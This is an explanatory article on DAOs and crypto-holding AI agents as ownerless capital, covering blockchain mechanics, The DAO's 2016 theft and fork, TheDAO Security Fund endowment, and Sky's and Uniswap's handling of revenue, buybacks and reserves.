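# Decentralized autonomous organizations and crypto-holding AI agents as ownerless capital

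## What it means for capital to have no owner

Capital ordinarily belongs to a person, company, foundation or state that can sell it, spend it or tell someone else how to use it. Ownerless capital consists of productive assets that no person or legal entity can claim, withdraw or direct as owner. Ownerlessness is a matter of degree, because a fund that its founder can no longer control may still depend on a committee or on whoever runs the computers.

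Blockchains made ownerless capital practical. A blockchain is a record of payments that many computers keep in common, and it lets a program hold money with no bank account and no company behind it. The largest users are decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, which are groups that keep their shared funds (their treasury) in such programs and usually vote on how to spend them. Major DAOs have more than $8 billion between them, according to *Concave is the New Linear* (2026). AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, came later. In the survey *Web3 × AI Agents* (2025), with figures updated to 1 September 2026, Shen, Zhang and colleagues counted 530,266 agent registrations on blockchains and 432,913 payments through one agent payment system on a single network. Registering an agent does not by itself put money in its wallet, and they found that the amounts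 of money involved were still limited.

### Ledgers and keys

The design goes back to *Bitcoin*, a 2008 paper by an author still known only by the pseudonym Nakamoto. Because anyone can copy a digital file, someone could spend the same digital coin twice. Banks prevent this by keeping the only list of who has what. Nakamoto proposed publishing every payment instead and having the whole network agree on the order of payments.

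To make a payment, the payer writes a short message that moves money from one address to another and signs it with a private key, a secret number that authorizes spending from the first address. The message goes out to computers across the network, which check that the signature is valid and that nobody has already spent the money. They bundle valid payments into a block. Each block contains a hash (a short fingerprint computed from data) of the block before it, so anyone who alters an old payment has to redo every block since.

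On Bitcoin, adding a block takes a great deal of computing work. Nakamoto calculated that an attacker with a tenth of the network's computing power has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of ever undoing a payment once six blocks have been added on top of it. Even then, the attacker could only take back their own payment, because rewriting the chain's history doesn't let them forge anyone else's signature. Ethereum, the blockchain with the most money in financial programs, has switched from this kind of work to staking, in which people lock up coins to help run the network and earn a yield.

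Bitcoin and Ethereum record balances without names. On Bitcoin, a balance is whatever an address has received and not yet spent; Ethereum keeps a running balance for each account. Anyone can open an Ethereum account for free by generating a random private key. The address is calculated from the key, and nobody can work out the key from the address. A wallet is just the application that manages an account. *Ethereum accounts*, a guide on ethereum.org, states, "You never really hold cryptocurrency, you hold private keys." Anyone who has the key, including a thief with a copy, controls the funds.

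Software can control crypto directly because a blockchain checks a signature, which a program can compute as well as a person can. A bank, by contrast, needs to know who its customer is. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, list escape from the "human-ownership model" of ordinary finance among the attractions of crypto for payments by AI agents, and unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers.

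People may still control the money in an AI agent's wallet. Somebody set up the wallet's key, and the operator of the machine that stores it may be able to read it, unless it is kept in a secure enclave, a sealed part of the processor. Newer Ethereum accounts also let a person give an agent limited authority to spend the person's money and take that authority back later, as Shen and colleagues describe.

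### Money with no key

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves assets according to rules in its code. On Ethereum it has an address and a balance like any other account, but no private key. Suppose its only rule is to send one ether (Ethereum's coin) to a particular address once a month, on request. Nobody, including the author, can withdraw more than that, because the code contains no instruction to do so. An Ethereum contract runs only when a transaction reaches it, so even a fund with no key holder does nothing until an outsider makes a request.

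Mistakes last as long as the rules do. OpenZeppelin publishes ready-made contract code, and its guide *How to set up on-chain governance* warns that in older versions of its voting software, money that ended up in the wrong one of two linked contracts was stuck there. Such money has no owner in any practical sense, but it can't be used either, so it hardly counts as capital.

Nobody can edit a contract's code once it is live, but developers can make the rules replaceable by using two contracts. One holds the money and forwards every request to the second, whose address it keeps in storage. Replacing that address changes the rules. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) reports 830,387 upgradeable contracts on two blockchains, only about 10% of which had ever been upgraded. The rest had kept the same rules so far, but those rules may not be permanent. Some financial contracts also have "guardian"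 accounts that can pause everything or freeze users' funds, according to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026). An immutable contract, which nobody can change or switch off, is the strict case of ownerless capital, but whether a given contract is immutable needs to be checked.

### How a vote moves money

Most DAOs want to spend money on things nobody foresaw, so they can't rely on a fixed rule. Instead, they issue tradable governance tokens and let the holders vote on spending.

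Suppose someone proposes that a DAO give a grant to a team of programmers. In OpenZeppelin's standard set-up, the proposal contains the payment instruction itself, including the amount and the team's address. The software records how many votes each account had at a set moment, so nobody can vote, pass the tokens to a friend and vote again. Token holders vote directly or through a delegate. If enough votes come in (the quorum) and a majority favours the grant, the instruction goes into a queue at a timelock, a contract that holds the treasury and enforces a waiting period. The wait gives people who dislike the decision time to leave. Then somebody sends a transaction to execute the proposal, and the timelock pays the team without a treasurer's signature.

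Uniswap is a large crypto exchange that runs on smart contracts. Under its *Governance Process*, last updated in April 2026, a proposer needs the votes of 1 million UNI, the DAO's token. Voting opens after two days and lasts seven, and a proposal needs 40 million votes in favour. After two more days in the timelock, anyone can execute a proposal that has passed. There are a billion UNI, so the votes of 4% of them are enough to move the treasury if few other holders vote against.

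Holders typically vote with about 5% of a DAO's circulating tokens, according to *Concave is the New Linear*. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from earlier research that in most DAOs, three wallets held more than half of the voting power used.

Many DAOs do not make payments automatically. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026), a second study by the same team, examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries. In 24 of them, members vote on the blockchain, where contracts can carry out the result. The other 24 vote on an outside website and rely on trusted people to act on the result. These people are often 5 to 20 active members who share a wallet, according to *What is a DAO?*, another ethereum.org guide. They could ignore the vote. On-chain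 voting has the opposite weakness, because contracts will carry out even a theft if the proposal passes. Pahari and colleagues describe how an attacker acquired enough votes in a DAO called Synthetify to pass a proposal that sent the attacker its treasury.

A DAO treasury is far from ownerless, because its token holders can jointly direct it and can vote to pay it out to themselves. Pahari and colleagues compare governance tokens to company shares, which also combine a vote with a claim to money. A holder usually has no right to withdraw a portion alone, but some DAOs grant that right to members who leave.

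### Taking out, benefiting, stopping

Ownership normally combines powers that these systems separate. For any such fund, it helps to ask separately who can withdraw the money, who benefits from it, and who can stop whatever runs it.

Suppose Ana, a programmer, puts $100,000 of stablecoins (tokens meant to keep the value of one dollar) into an immutable contract. The contract can only lend the money through any of five lending markets and send the interest to her town's library. An AI agent on a rented server picks the market each week. Nobody can withdraw the $100,000, including Ana, the library, the agent and the hosting company. The hosting company has no claim on the money, but unlike Ana and the library, it can stop the agent by switching off the server. The money would then stay in whichever market the agent chose last.

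Small changes to the set-up change the answers. If Ana kept a key that can upgrade the contract, she could take everything, even though nothing would ordinarily look different. If the library could dismiss the agent and pick another, it would be close to being an owner. Someone who fed Ana's agent false figures could also steer the money into a crooked market without using a key. Buterin (2014), in *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*, a guide by one of Ethereum's founders, observed that controlling all the information behind a decision is no different from making it directly.

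### When capital keeps itself going

A fund can be beyond everyone's reach and still run dry. Whether it lasts comes down to a sum:

next year's capital = this year's capital + return + earned income − running costs − payouts to people

Return is what the assets yield by themselves, through interest, staking or a change in price. Earned income comes from customers. Running costs include servers, transaction fees and hired programmers. Payouts are what people receive as beneficiaries, such as dividends or buybacks. In a buyback, a DAO uses income to buy its own tokens, which raises the price of the rest. A grant is a running cost if it buys work the operation needs and a payout if it is a gift. Capital perpetuates itself only if the total does not shrink over time.

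Suppose a fund starts the year with $1,000,000, makes a 4% return, earns $30,000 from customers, spends $50,000 on running costs and pays out $10,000:

$1,000,000 + $40,000 + $30,000 − $50,000 − $10,000 = $1,010,000

It has grown by 1%, from $1,000,000 to $1,010,000. It could have paid out at most $20,000 without shrinking; a payout of $30,000 would have left it with $990,000. If prices rise by 3% a year, the $1,010,000 buys less than the original million did. With no customers, the same operation would need $1.25 million earning 4% to cover its costs, with nothing left to pay anyone.

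Two things can make the sum look better than it is. The first is money from gifts and sales of new tokens, which raises the balance but is new capital from outside, so it counts as neither return nor earned income. The second is own-token holdings, meaning the DAO's own governance tokens held in its treasury. In 28 of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, the treasury held at least 10% of all the tokens ever issued. These tokens are likely to be worth least when the DAO most needs to sell them. If half of the $1 million above were own tokens and their price fell by a fifth, the DAO would lose $100,000, or ten years of the $10,000 surplus.

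### Storage programs and self-owning cars

The idea of software that pays its own running costs is older than Ethereum. Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* traces it to a 2011 forum post by a user called julz, which the programmer Gregory Maxwell then elaborated. Maxwell's *StorJ* (2011) sketches a file-storage service that takes payment in bitcoin. A customer sends enough to cover at least a day's hosting and one download. When the balance runs out, downloads stop, and eventually the program deletes the file. The program uses its revenue to rent the server it runs on. When it has a surplus, it starts a copy of itself with another hosting company.

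Maxwell wrote that a program like StorJ would deal with people "as a peer, not as a tool", though he didn't assume it would be very intelligent. StorJ can't work out how to install itself on a new host, so it buys the knowledge. A person offers a script for the host and puts up the money to start a copy there. The parent program tests the copy, sends it customers and takes a share of its profits. Once the copy has proved itself, the investor gets the money back with interest, and the copy takes control of its own funds. From then on it owes that investor nothing and can spend what it earns on hosting and further copies.

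The host was the weak point because it could read the wallet file and take the coins. Maxwell proposed moving wallets only to hosts where earlier copies had long survived. The Bitcoin Wiki article proposes tamper-resistant hardware. Maxwell also imagined StorJ programs forming corporations to own their assets, which would have given those assets a legal owner again.

Mike Hearn, a Bitcoin developer who had worked at Google, took up the theme at the Turing Festival in Edinburgh on 23 August 2013, according to Duivestein's *THE FUTURE OF MONEY* (2014). His best-known example is a driverless taxi that owns itself, which the BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?* presents as a thought experiment. The car would keep its profits low, pay for fuel, insurance and repairs, and hire programmers to improve its code, testing each update on half of its trips. Cars with spare money would pool it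 to order new ones from a factory. Each new car would pay a share of its profits to the cars that bought it until it had repaid this "birth loan", and a car that couldn't cover its costs would end up as salvage. Hearn chose bitcoin because its wallets aren't restricted to people and organizations.

David Bailey, a car-industry expert at Aston Business School, told the BBC that big fleets would still buy and build more cheaply and so out-compete self-owning cars. His objection concerns earned income rather than keys or law, and it applies to any small ownerless business that keeps its margins thin.

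Buterin's 2014 guide tried to define the field's terms. An autonomous agent needs no particular human involvement, and nobody has to know that it exists. A computer virus is a crude example, and a cloud service that rents servers and copies itself onto them would be a more useful one. A DAO also runs itself, but it depends on hiring people for jobs it can't do, an arrangement Buterin described as "automation at the center, humans at the edges". Both have what Buterin called internal capital, which is property they can use to reward people for useful work. The line between the two is blurry. StorJ, for example, runs by itself but buys scripts and graphic design from humans.

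Buterin also distinguished a DAO from a decentralized organization, in which people make the decisions and code enforces them. A majority of members acting together to control the organization is a malfunction in a DAO, but it is how a decentralized organization is meant to work. Bitcoin acted like a decentralized organization in 2013, when an accident split its ledger in two and the operators of the main mining pools, the groups that add its blocks, agreed in a chat room which version to abandon.

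According to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026), Buterin described today's dominant DAO as a treasury controlled by token-holder votes, and called the design inefficient and vulnerable to capture. By the 2014 definitions, most of these would be decentralized organizations rather than DAOs, because they have humans at the center.

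## The DAO of 2016: a fund run by code and the ether nobody claimed

The first DAO to hold a large sum was called The DAO. It was a venture capital fund on Ethereum whose token holders would vote on its investments. The start-up Slock.it wrote its code. By 26 May 2016, three weeks into a public sale, the fund had raised 11.5 million ether, then worth $150 million. *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on "The DAO"* (Mark, Zamfir and Sirer, 2016) described the sale as the largest crowdfunding event in history and put the fund's share of all existing ether at 16%.

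### Votes, profits and the split

Buyers sent ether to a smart contract and received tokens in return. One ether bought 100 tokens at first, and late buyers paid up to 1.5 ether for the same number. Anyone who wanted funding would submit a proposal, and holders would vote on it in proportion to their tokens. If it passed, the contract would pay out the ether. Profits from the project would return to the pool, where holders could reinvest or distribute them. A few well-known figures from the Ethereum world, called "curators", kept the list of addresses that the contract could pay.

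The plan's weak point was getting money back from the companies it funded. Code could release ether to a company but couldn't make the company send any back. *Revisiting "The DAO"* (2017), a study by the crypto exchange BitMEX, listed the handling of profits among the design's flaws. It also noted that each new project would have created its own class of tokens with its own risks, so DAO tokens would no longer all have been worth the same.

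Holders who disagreed with the majority could leave through a "split". Without this option, anyone who gathered more than half of the votes could have awarded themselves the whole pool. A dissenter opened a split proposal and waited seven days. The contract then destroyed the dissenter's tokens and moved the matching share of ether into a new "child DAO". Nobody could withdraw the ether during the child DAO's set-up period of about 27 days, so leaving took more than a month. Some later DAOs offered simpler exits.

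Mark and colleagues wanted the fund to stop before it invested anything. They argued that its rules gave investors reasons to vote strategically rather than say what they thought of a proposal. For example, voting locked a holder's tokens until the vote closed, so an investor who expected a bad investment to pass could do better by leaving than by voting no.

### The theft

On 17 June 2016, before The DAO had funded any projects, an attacker used the split to steal from it. The contract sent a departing member's ether first and updated its records afterwards. Each time the attacker's contract received a payment, it requested the same payment again while the records still showed the full balance. Repeating this moved about 3.6 million ether, around a third of the fund, into a child DAO that the attacker controlled. The price of ether fell from about $20 to $15 on the news, which is partly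 why estimates of the loss differ. Hacking Distributed (2016), a blog by academic computer scientists, put the loss at $53 million, and Morris (2016), in *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*, put it at more than $60 million.

The child DAO's waiting period kept the thief from withdrawing anything for almost four weeks. In the meantime, a group of friendly hackers, including Slock.it employee Griff Green, used the same exploit to drain the rest of the fund, about $100 million. They had no time for a seven-day vote, so they joined a split that was about to close. Nothing in the code distinguished Green's group from the thief, since the contract had let both withdraw ether.

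### The fork and the argument over it

The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the blockchain's development, published a first proposal on the day of the theft. Its *Critical Update Re* (2016) called for computers on the network to refuse any transaction that reduced the balance of The DAO or its children. That would have frozen the ether without returning it to anyone.

On 20 July 2016, most Ethereum users switched to new software that moved the ether from The DAO and its child DAOs into a withdrawal contract, where token holders could collect 1 ether for every 100 tokens. Other people's payments were not affected. This kind of change is called a hard fork. The old software rejects it, so everyone who runs the blockchain has to choose a version.

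Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) had set out the dilemma within hours of the theft. If people can reverse a smart contract, it is hard to see what makes it better than a paper one. But letting a thief empty the fund would be "a depressing end to an exciting experiment." The attacker also had 4.5% of all ether, which Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) describes as enough to destabilize the whole system.

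Opponents disliked the precedent, and some distrusted the people setting it. A post from the blockchain company IOG, *Some history, some musings and my take*, called the proposed fork an extremely bad idea and a symptom of bad governance. Several of Ethereum's founders had started companies with investors whose interests differed from the network's. The post argued that the Foundation should have been the neutral party.

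About 10% of the community rejected the fork and kept the original chain going as Ethereum Classic, according to Crypto Valley Journal. Exchanges began listing its coin four days after the fork. The theft was never reversed on that chain, and BitMEX found that in November 2017 the attacker still appeared to control coins worth about $60 million. Ethereum Classic still exists, but most developers stayed with the forked chain, which kept the Ethereum name.

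No private key could have undone the theft, but a majority of the people running Ethereum reversed it by agreeing on a different record of who had what. An immutable contract is therefore only as fixed as the blockchain underneath it. Still, the reversal took a month of public argument and a loss large enough to threaten the network, and an ordinary fund is unlikely to be worth that much trouble, whether to rescue it or to confiscate it. It also split Ethereum permanently, because the majority couldn't make the dissenters give up the old ledger. The dissenters mostly lost value, since a coin is worth little on a chain that few people use.

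### Why the tokens were securities

In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published a report finding that DAO tokens were securities, so federal securities law applied to their sale. US courts use a test from the 1946 case *SEC v. Howey*, under which an investment contract exists when people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others.

Buyers had put in something of value and hoped for a share of the profits. The harder question was whether those profits would come from "the efforts of others", because token holders voted on the investments. The SEC decided that their votes didn't amount to real control. Token holders relied on Slock.it and its founders to build and promote the fund, and on the curators to decide which proposals reached a vote. They were also too scattered, and mostly too anonymous, to act together. The SEC stressed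 that the answer depends on a deal's economic realities, not its terminology or technology. It brought no charges, but its reasoning matters for any fund described as running itself, because the SEC considered the people whose work investors depended on, not just the contract.

### The ether left over

The fork restored about 97% of the money to token holders, according to Cryptonewz's *From 2016 hack to $150M Endowment* (2026). Most of the remainder existed because the token price had risen during the sale. The withdrawal contract paid everyone 1 ether per 100 tokens, although late buyers had paid more. They could reclaim the excess, around 344,000 ether, through a separate contract called ExtraBalance. *The DAO Returns* (Capozzalo and Russo, 2026) reports that about 80% of it went back to them. The other 70,500 ether stayed in the contract. Another 4,600 ether's worth, mostly DAO tokens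 that people had sent to the wrong address, ended up in a wallet that the curators shared.

On 2 August 2016 the curators announced that they would give any ether still unclaimed after 31 January 2017 to a non-profit for smart contract security, or destroy it if no such body existed. They did neither. Meanwhile, the price of ether rose so much that, by BitMEX's calculation, the unclaimed money in all the withdrawal contracts was worth more by June 2017 than The DAO had originally raised.

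The pledge was nearly forgotten until 2025, when a 17-year-old developer known as Fade came across it while reading old contracts. Fade suggested the idea to pcaversaccio, the pseudonymous co-founder of SEAL 911, a volunteer hotline for victims of crypto theft. The hotline needed funding. Fade had found only the $14 million in the shared wallet, but Green, whom pcaversaccio contacted, knew about another $200 million in ExtraBalance.

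On 29 January 2026 the curators announced TheDAO Security Fund, with about 75,000 ether, then worth $220 million. They planned to stake 69,420 of it and spend the yield on Ethereum's security. The main withdrawal contract would stay unchanged, according to CryptoSlate's *TheDAO's leftover rescue money sat for a decade*, and people could also keep claiming from ExtraBalance. The curators acted partly out of fear that the money would be stolen. Green told reporters that six volunteers had been guarding $300 million with ten-year-old keys. By Capozzalo and Russo's account, a thief would have needed to compromise only three of the volunteers.

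### What the endowment earns and pays for

Gitcoin's *TheDAO Security Fund* (2026) lists seven curators who now oversee the fund: Green, pcaversaccio, Vitalik Buterin, Taylor Monahan, Jordi Baylina, Alex Van de Sande and Pol Lanski. The staking runs through Dappnode, a company that makes software for running blockchain computers. The plan spreads those computers over six continents and divides the staking keys into pieces, so that an attacker can't misuse the keys by compromising just one machine. The ether was staked by March 2026, according to EtherWorld's *An Introduction to Ethereum's DAO-Funded Security Model* (2026).

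The announcement promised about $8 million a year, which assumes a yield near 4% and a price near $2,800:

69,420 ether × 4% × $2,800 ≈ $7.8 million

Both assumptions now look generous. CF Benchmarks' *CF ETH Staking Reward Rate* (2026) put the going rate at 2.74% on 11 May, which would bring in about 1,900 ether a year. Second-quarter data from the staking company Figment (2026) imply slightly less, around 4.5 ether a day or 1,650 a year. Green had estimated four to five a day. In late November ether traded at about $1,670, so the yield was worth roughly $3 million a year before costs. Harrison (2026) reported in *Security Alliance's latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave* that the whole fund was down to $116 million. Staking preserves the number of coins but doesn't protect against a fall in their price, which is a difficulty for a fund whose recipients have bills in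 dollars.

The first grants came in February 2026. According to TheDAO Security Fund's *Our first action supporting SEAL 911 and SEAL*, the volunteers at SEAL 911 received 133.7 ether, and their parent organization, the Security Alliance, received 69. Both also get a small daily payment. The fund chose these recipients directly and said it would distribute later money through rounds open to more people.

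For its first such round, in April, the fund put up 500 ether to match donations from the public. It used quadratic funding, which favours many small donors over a few large ones. The standard formula scores each project by adding up the square roots of its donations and squaring the total, and projects share the pool according to their scores. A hundred gifts of $1 score 10,000, while one gift of $100 scores 100. Giveth's *A Month Focused on Ethereum Security* reports that, with help from outside companies, 134 projects divided more than 638 ether.

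A second round opened in September. This time a project had to raise a quarter of its target from donors before it could receive anything from the fund. Even the Security Alliance's three projects struggled, having collected $206 towards a combined goal of $370,000 when a contributor complained in public. Roughly a day later the total was about $47,000, but Harrison reported that all three were still short of the threshold.

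The fund is also recruiting up to 200 security experts as voters. An AI agent uses public records of the applicants' work to score them against criteria that Green drafted. The experts vote anonymously, but Green and a few colleagues know who holds which vote, so the voters have to trust them to keep that secret.

### New trustees

Former buyers can still claim most of the endowment, so it isn't ownerless. The curators have left only about 1,080 ether unstaked in ExtraBalance to pay them, and a large claim would require unstaking more. CryptoSlate asked whether the old claims are exhausted or dormant, and who will judge the disputed ones. Abandoned-property law governs whether ten years without a claim counts as giving up property.

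The curators can also direct the money. In announcing the fund they wrote of "the funds we control", and they showed that control by moving tens of thousands of ether that belonged to other people. They are more like trustees than owners, since they have promised to honour every valid claim and to spend the yield on a public purpose. But only their word and reputation hold them to those promises. They missed the deadline in their 2016 pledge by nine years and faced no consequences.

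Several of the new trustees also have ties to organizations that the fund pays or relies on. The first grant went to the hotline that pcaversaccio co-founded. Green co-founded Giveth, which hosted the first public round, and Lanski works at Dappnode. Ethereum's community of security experts is small, so some overlap was probably unavoidable, and the grants are public. A charity's regulator would still want to know which trustees recuse themselves from which decisions.

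The main withdrawal contract comes closer to having nobody in charge. It pays 1 ether to anyone who hands in 100 tokens, and the curators have said they will leave it alone. But the ether there earns nothing, and it is still owed to whoever holds the matching tokens. Neglect can also leave a contract open to theft, as it did for ten years with another one left over from The DAO. Protos' *The DAO hacked again, but this time it's the good guys* reported that friendly hackers had to break into that contract in 2026 to remove some 50 ether, worth more than $100,000.

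## Sky and Uniswap: what DAOs do with their income

Sky and Uniswap earn their income from customers, unlike TheDAO Security Fund, which is funded by the yield on money that other people left behind. Sky, a lender known as MakerDAO until 2024, had revenue of $338 million in 2025. By the end of that year, traders on the Uniswap exchange were paying fees at a rate of about $600 million a year. Token holders in both DAOs vote on what to do with the income, and both groups have voted to send some of it to themselves rather than leave it all in the business.

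### How Sky makes money

Sky issues two stablecoins, USDS and the older DAI. In the original design, a borrower locks up, say, $150 of ether in a smart contract and receives $100 in newly created DAI. The borrower pays interest and gets the ether back after repaying the loan. If the ether loses too much value, the contract sells it to cover the debt.

Much of the lending now goes through semi-independent businesses that Sky calls agents, though they are not AI agents. The best known are Spark and Grove. They borrow USDS from Sky and lend or invest it at a higher rate. They accounted for $6.84 billion at the end of June, or 55% of the assets behind the stablecoins, according to *Sky Protocol Achieves 2nd Straight Quarter with Over $100M in Revenue* (2026), a release from the Sky Frontier Foundation, a Cayman Islands body that promotes Sky. About $2.58 billion of that was with six financial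 firms. The asset manager Janus Henderson had $1.24 billion, and $713 million was in BUIDL, a BlackRock fund that invests in US Treasury bills and similar assets.

Anyone with USDS can deposit it and earn the Sky Savings Rate, which was 3.6% in June, and savers had $5.52 billion on deposit. Sky profits from the difference between what borrowers pay and what savers receive.

From April to June 2026 Sky had gross revenue of $107.35 million. Each dollar of it went roughly as follows:

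| Use | Cents |
|---|---|
| Cost of funds, mostly interest to savers | 63 |
| Running costs | 6 |
| Added to reserves | 28 |
| Buybacks of SKY, the governance token | 3 |

The reserves, also called the surplus buffer, cover the loss when a borrower defaults and the collateral is worth less than the debt, so that every USDS still has a dollar of assets behind it. At the end of June, Sky's assets exceeded what it owed by only $90 million, or 0.7% of its $12.32 billion balance sheet. In 2025 the ratings agency S&P gave Sky a B-, the same rating as the government bonds of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, partly because of the small buffer.

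The research firm Four Pillars thinks the ratio is less worrying than it would be at a bank, because Sky's borrowers put up collateral worth more than they borrow and Sky's contracts can sell it automatically. That argument is reasonable for loans against ether but weaker for the newer business. In March 2026 a group of new agents began deploying $1 billion with partners that include a mortgage lender, and a contract can't sell a mortgage as quickly as it can sell ether.

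### The shortfall of March 2020

Even ether can be hard to sell in time. On 12 March 2020, during the market panic over the coronavirus, the price of ether fell more than 40% in about a day. MakerDAO's contracts put many borrowers' collateral up for auction. Ethereum was so congested that most bidders couldn't get their bids through, and a few people won ether by bidding nothing. Afterwards, over $5 million of the DAI in circulation had no collateral behind it.

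The buffer was too small to cover the gap, so under the rules a contract created new MKR, the governance token at the time, auctioned it for DAI, and destroyed the DAI. About 21,000 new MKR sold for 5.3 million DAI, which was enough to close the gap. There were about a million MKR, so the sale diluted existing holders by about 2%. They absorbed the loss, as a bank's shareholders do before its depositors.

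Sky can still fall back on issuing and selling new SKY. Its founder, Rune Christensen, listed this among the ways to rescue the stablecoins if the buffer fails, according to DL News' *Sky slashes buybacks 87% to boost stablecoin reserves*. Another is to take back the start-up money Sky gave its agents, about $25 million of which was recoverable in March 2026.

How much new SKY would a larger hole take? Suppose Sky lost 1% of its $12.32 billion in assets and its agents absorbed none of the loss. The $82.4 million in reserves at the end of June would leave about $41 million to find:

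$123 million − $82 million = $41 million

At the late-November price of $0.041, that means selling a billion new tokens, or about 4% of those in circulation. A 3% loss would require selling 7 billion, or about 30%. Sky could not sell that many at $0.041, because buyers would know why it was selling. The 2020 rescue worked because the shortfall was small compared with the value of the token.

### Paying out more than it earned

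In February 2025 Sky began spending $300,000 a day on buybacks. A contract takes USDS from Sky's income and swaps it for SKY on Uniswap. The SKY then goes to stakers, the holders who lock up their tokens to vote. Because the tokens are distributed to holders, the programme is more like a dividend than an ordinary buyback, and its recipients are also the people who vote on it.

The buyback programme had cost $116.6 million by mid-March 2026, according to DL News. At $300,000 a day, Sky spent about $95 million of that in 2025. The Sky Frontier Foundation's *Sky Ecosystem Q1 2026 Quarterly Report* (2026) gives a surplus of $46.04 million for January to March 2026, or 92.4% of the surplus for all of 2025. This implies a 2025 surplus of about $50 million, so Sky spent nearly twice its surplus on buybacks that year. In the second quarter of 2025, Sky had a surplus of $32.04 million but still ended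 up $8.15 million short, so it must have paid holders about $40 million in those three months.

One reason is that voters had fixed the buyback at a dollar amount per day, so it didn't shrink when profits did or grow with the loan book.

In December 2025 the Sky Frontier Foundation's *Annual State of Sky Ecosystem* (2025) reported "annualized" profits of $168 million, a figure scaled up from a recent period to a full year. Actual profit for the year was less than a third of that. Four Pillars, using its own accounting, calculates that Sky lost $90.81 million in 2025. That result is about $140 million below the actual profit figure, and the buybacks would explain two thirds of the difference if Four Pillars counted them as a cost.

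Sky's revenue rose 10% in 2025 while its operating expenses fell 63%, according to the Sky Frontier Foundation's *Sky Ecosystem Q4 Update and 2026 Outlook Summary* (2026). The supply of USDS, its stablecoin, grew 74% that year. A larger supply requires a larger buffer, but critics pointed out that the buffer was at its lowest in years.

### The turn to reserves

In March 2026, SKY holders voted to cut the buybacks from $300,000 a day to $37,600. Sky's *Atlas Edit Weekly Cycle Proposal* (2026) included the cut in a bundle of seven edits to Sky's rulebook, along with items such as correcting the order of three documents. Such a bundle passes if "yes" votes outnumber "no" votes and total at least 480 million SKY, about 2% of the tokens in circulation.

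Christensen justified the cut by citing the war in Iran, which he expected to cause an oil shock that would break "a lot of financial infrastructure". DL News reported that the cut was to last three months. Holders went further in April, when they voted on raising the buffer's target to $150 million and on a new order for using income. Under that order, income goes first to security and maintenance, then to the buffer, and whatever is left goes to buybacks and staking rewards.

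| | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross revenue | $338m | $123.8m | $107.4m |
| Running costs | n/a | $14.7m | $6.8m |
| Surplus | about $50m | $46.0m | $33.3m |
| Buybacks | about $95m | about $22m | $3.4m |
| Reserves at end of period | n/a | $50.9m | $82.4m |

Sky kept 90% of its surplus in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue held up in the third quarter, and net revenue (revenue minus the cost of funds) rose 11.8%, according to the Sky Frontier Foundation's *Institutional Use of Sky Protocol Deepens in Q3 as Net Revenue Rises* (2026).

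Savers gave up far less than token holders. Within the same few weeks, the savings rate fell from 4% to 3.75%, while buybacks fell by seven eighths. According to Four Pillars, Sky has to keep paying savers because they can withdraw their money the same day if the rate is poor, whereas token holders can only sell to somebody else, which takes no money out of Sky.

The DAO still rewards stakers, but it pays them in SKY from its own stock of the token rather than in dollars. This uses none of Sky's income, but holders who don't stake own a shrinking share of the total as the number of tokens grows. Four Pillars estimated the growth at about 7% a year, worth $118 million in the spring of 2026, slightly more than its estimate of Sky's yearly earnings.

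Some of the money went into expansion. In March Sky's voters approved $70 million of starting capital for new agents, and Grove received $25 million in April. These are ordinary investments, because the agents borrow from Sky and pay it interest.

Sky plans to relax its policy of holding back profits. Under the plan in the Sky Frontier Foundation's *Sky Ecosystem* (2026), an update for March, Sky will stop paying stakers from its stock of SKY once that stock is nearly used up. Half of net profits will then go to stakers, partly as dollars and partly through buybacks, and half will stay in the buffer.

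### The founder's loan

Holders can also borrow dollars against their tokens, which requires no payout from the DAO. Sky has a separate lending pool for this. Savers who want a higher return deposit USDS, and SKY stakers borrow it with their staked SKY as collateral.

The largest borrower was Christensen. In November 2026 the price of SKY fell to $0.041, down 58% from its peak in October, and borrowers had taken every dollar in the pool, so savers couldn't withdraw. Sky raised the interest rate to its ceiling of 50% a year, which attracted little new money. *USDS stakers drain Sky liquidity pool in 24 seconds* (Wise, 2026) reported that Christensen repaid $3 million on 23 November and that other users, some of them bots, withdrew all of it within 24 seconds. Christensen still owed about $77 million to the pool, which had assets of $158.7 million.

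An analyst cited by Wise calculated that Christensen would have to sell roughly 2 billion SKY, between 8% and 9% of the supply, to repay everything he had borrowed. Selling that much on the open market would push the price down further, so he was looking for institutions to buy it privately. He apologized for borrowing without thinking about what would happen if rates jumped.

Any losses in the pool fall on the people who chose to lend to it, not on ordinary USDS savers. According to the pool's documentation, these lenders have to "trust Sky governance completely". Christensen has no special power to withdraw Sky's reserves, but he holds a very large block of its tokens, and half of one of its lending pools depends on his personal finances.

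### Why Uniswap went years without taking a fee

Uniswap is an exchange where traders swap tokens with a pool instead of with each other. Members of the public, called liquidity providers, deposit pairs of tokens in the pool, and a formula sets the price at which traders swap one for the other. In version 2 of the exchange, a trader pays 0.3% of each swap, and for more than five years all of it went to the liquidity providers.

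The code had always allowed the DAO to turn on a "fee switch", which would divert part of the 0.3% from the liquidity providers. UNI holders controlled that switch from the token's launch in September 2020 and left it off.

The commercial reason is that anyone can copy Uniswap's design, so liquidity providers who earn less may move their deposits to a rival. That would worsen Uniswap's prices and drive traders away as well.

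The law was probably the bigger obstacle. Earlier plans for the switch included paying part of the fees directly to token holders, according to The Defiant's *Uniswap Passes 'UNIfication' Fee Switch Proposal*. A token that pays its holders a share of the profits looks a lot like the DAO tokens that the SEC found to be securities in 2017. In 2024 the SEC warned Uniswap Labs, the company that develops the exchange, that it might sue. That May the Uniswap Foundation, a non-profit that supports the DAO, put off a vote on sharing fees after a stakeholder raised a new concern. The SEC dropped its investigation in February 2025, and later that year the DAO adopted a legal wrapper in Wyoming.

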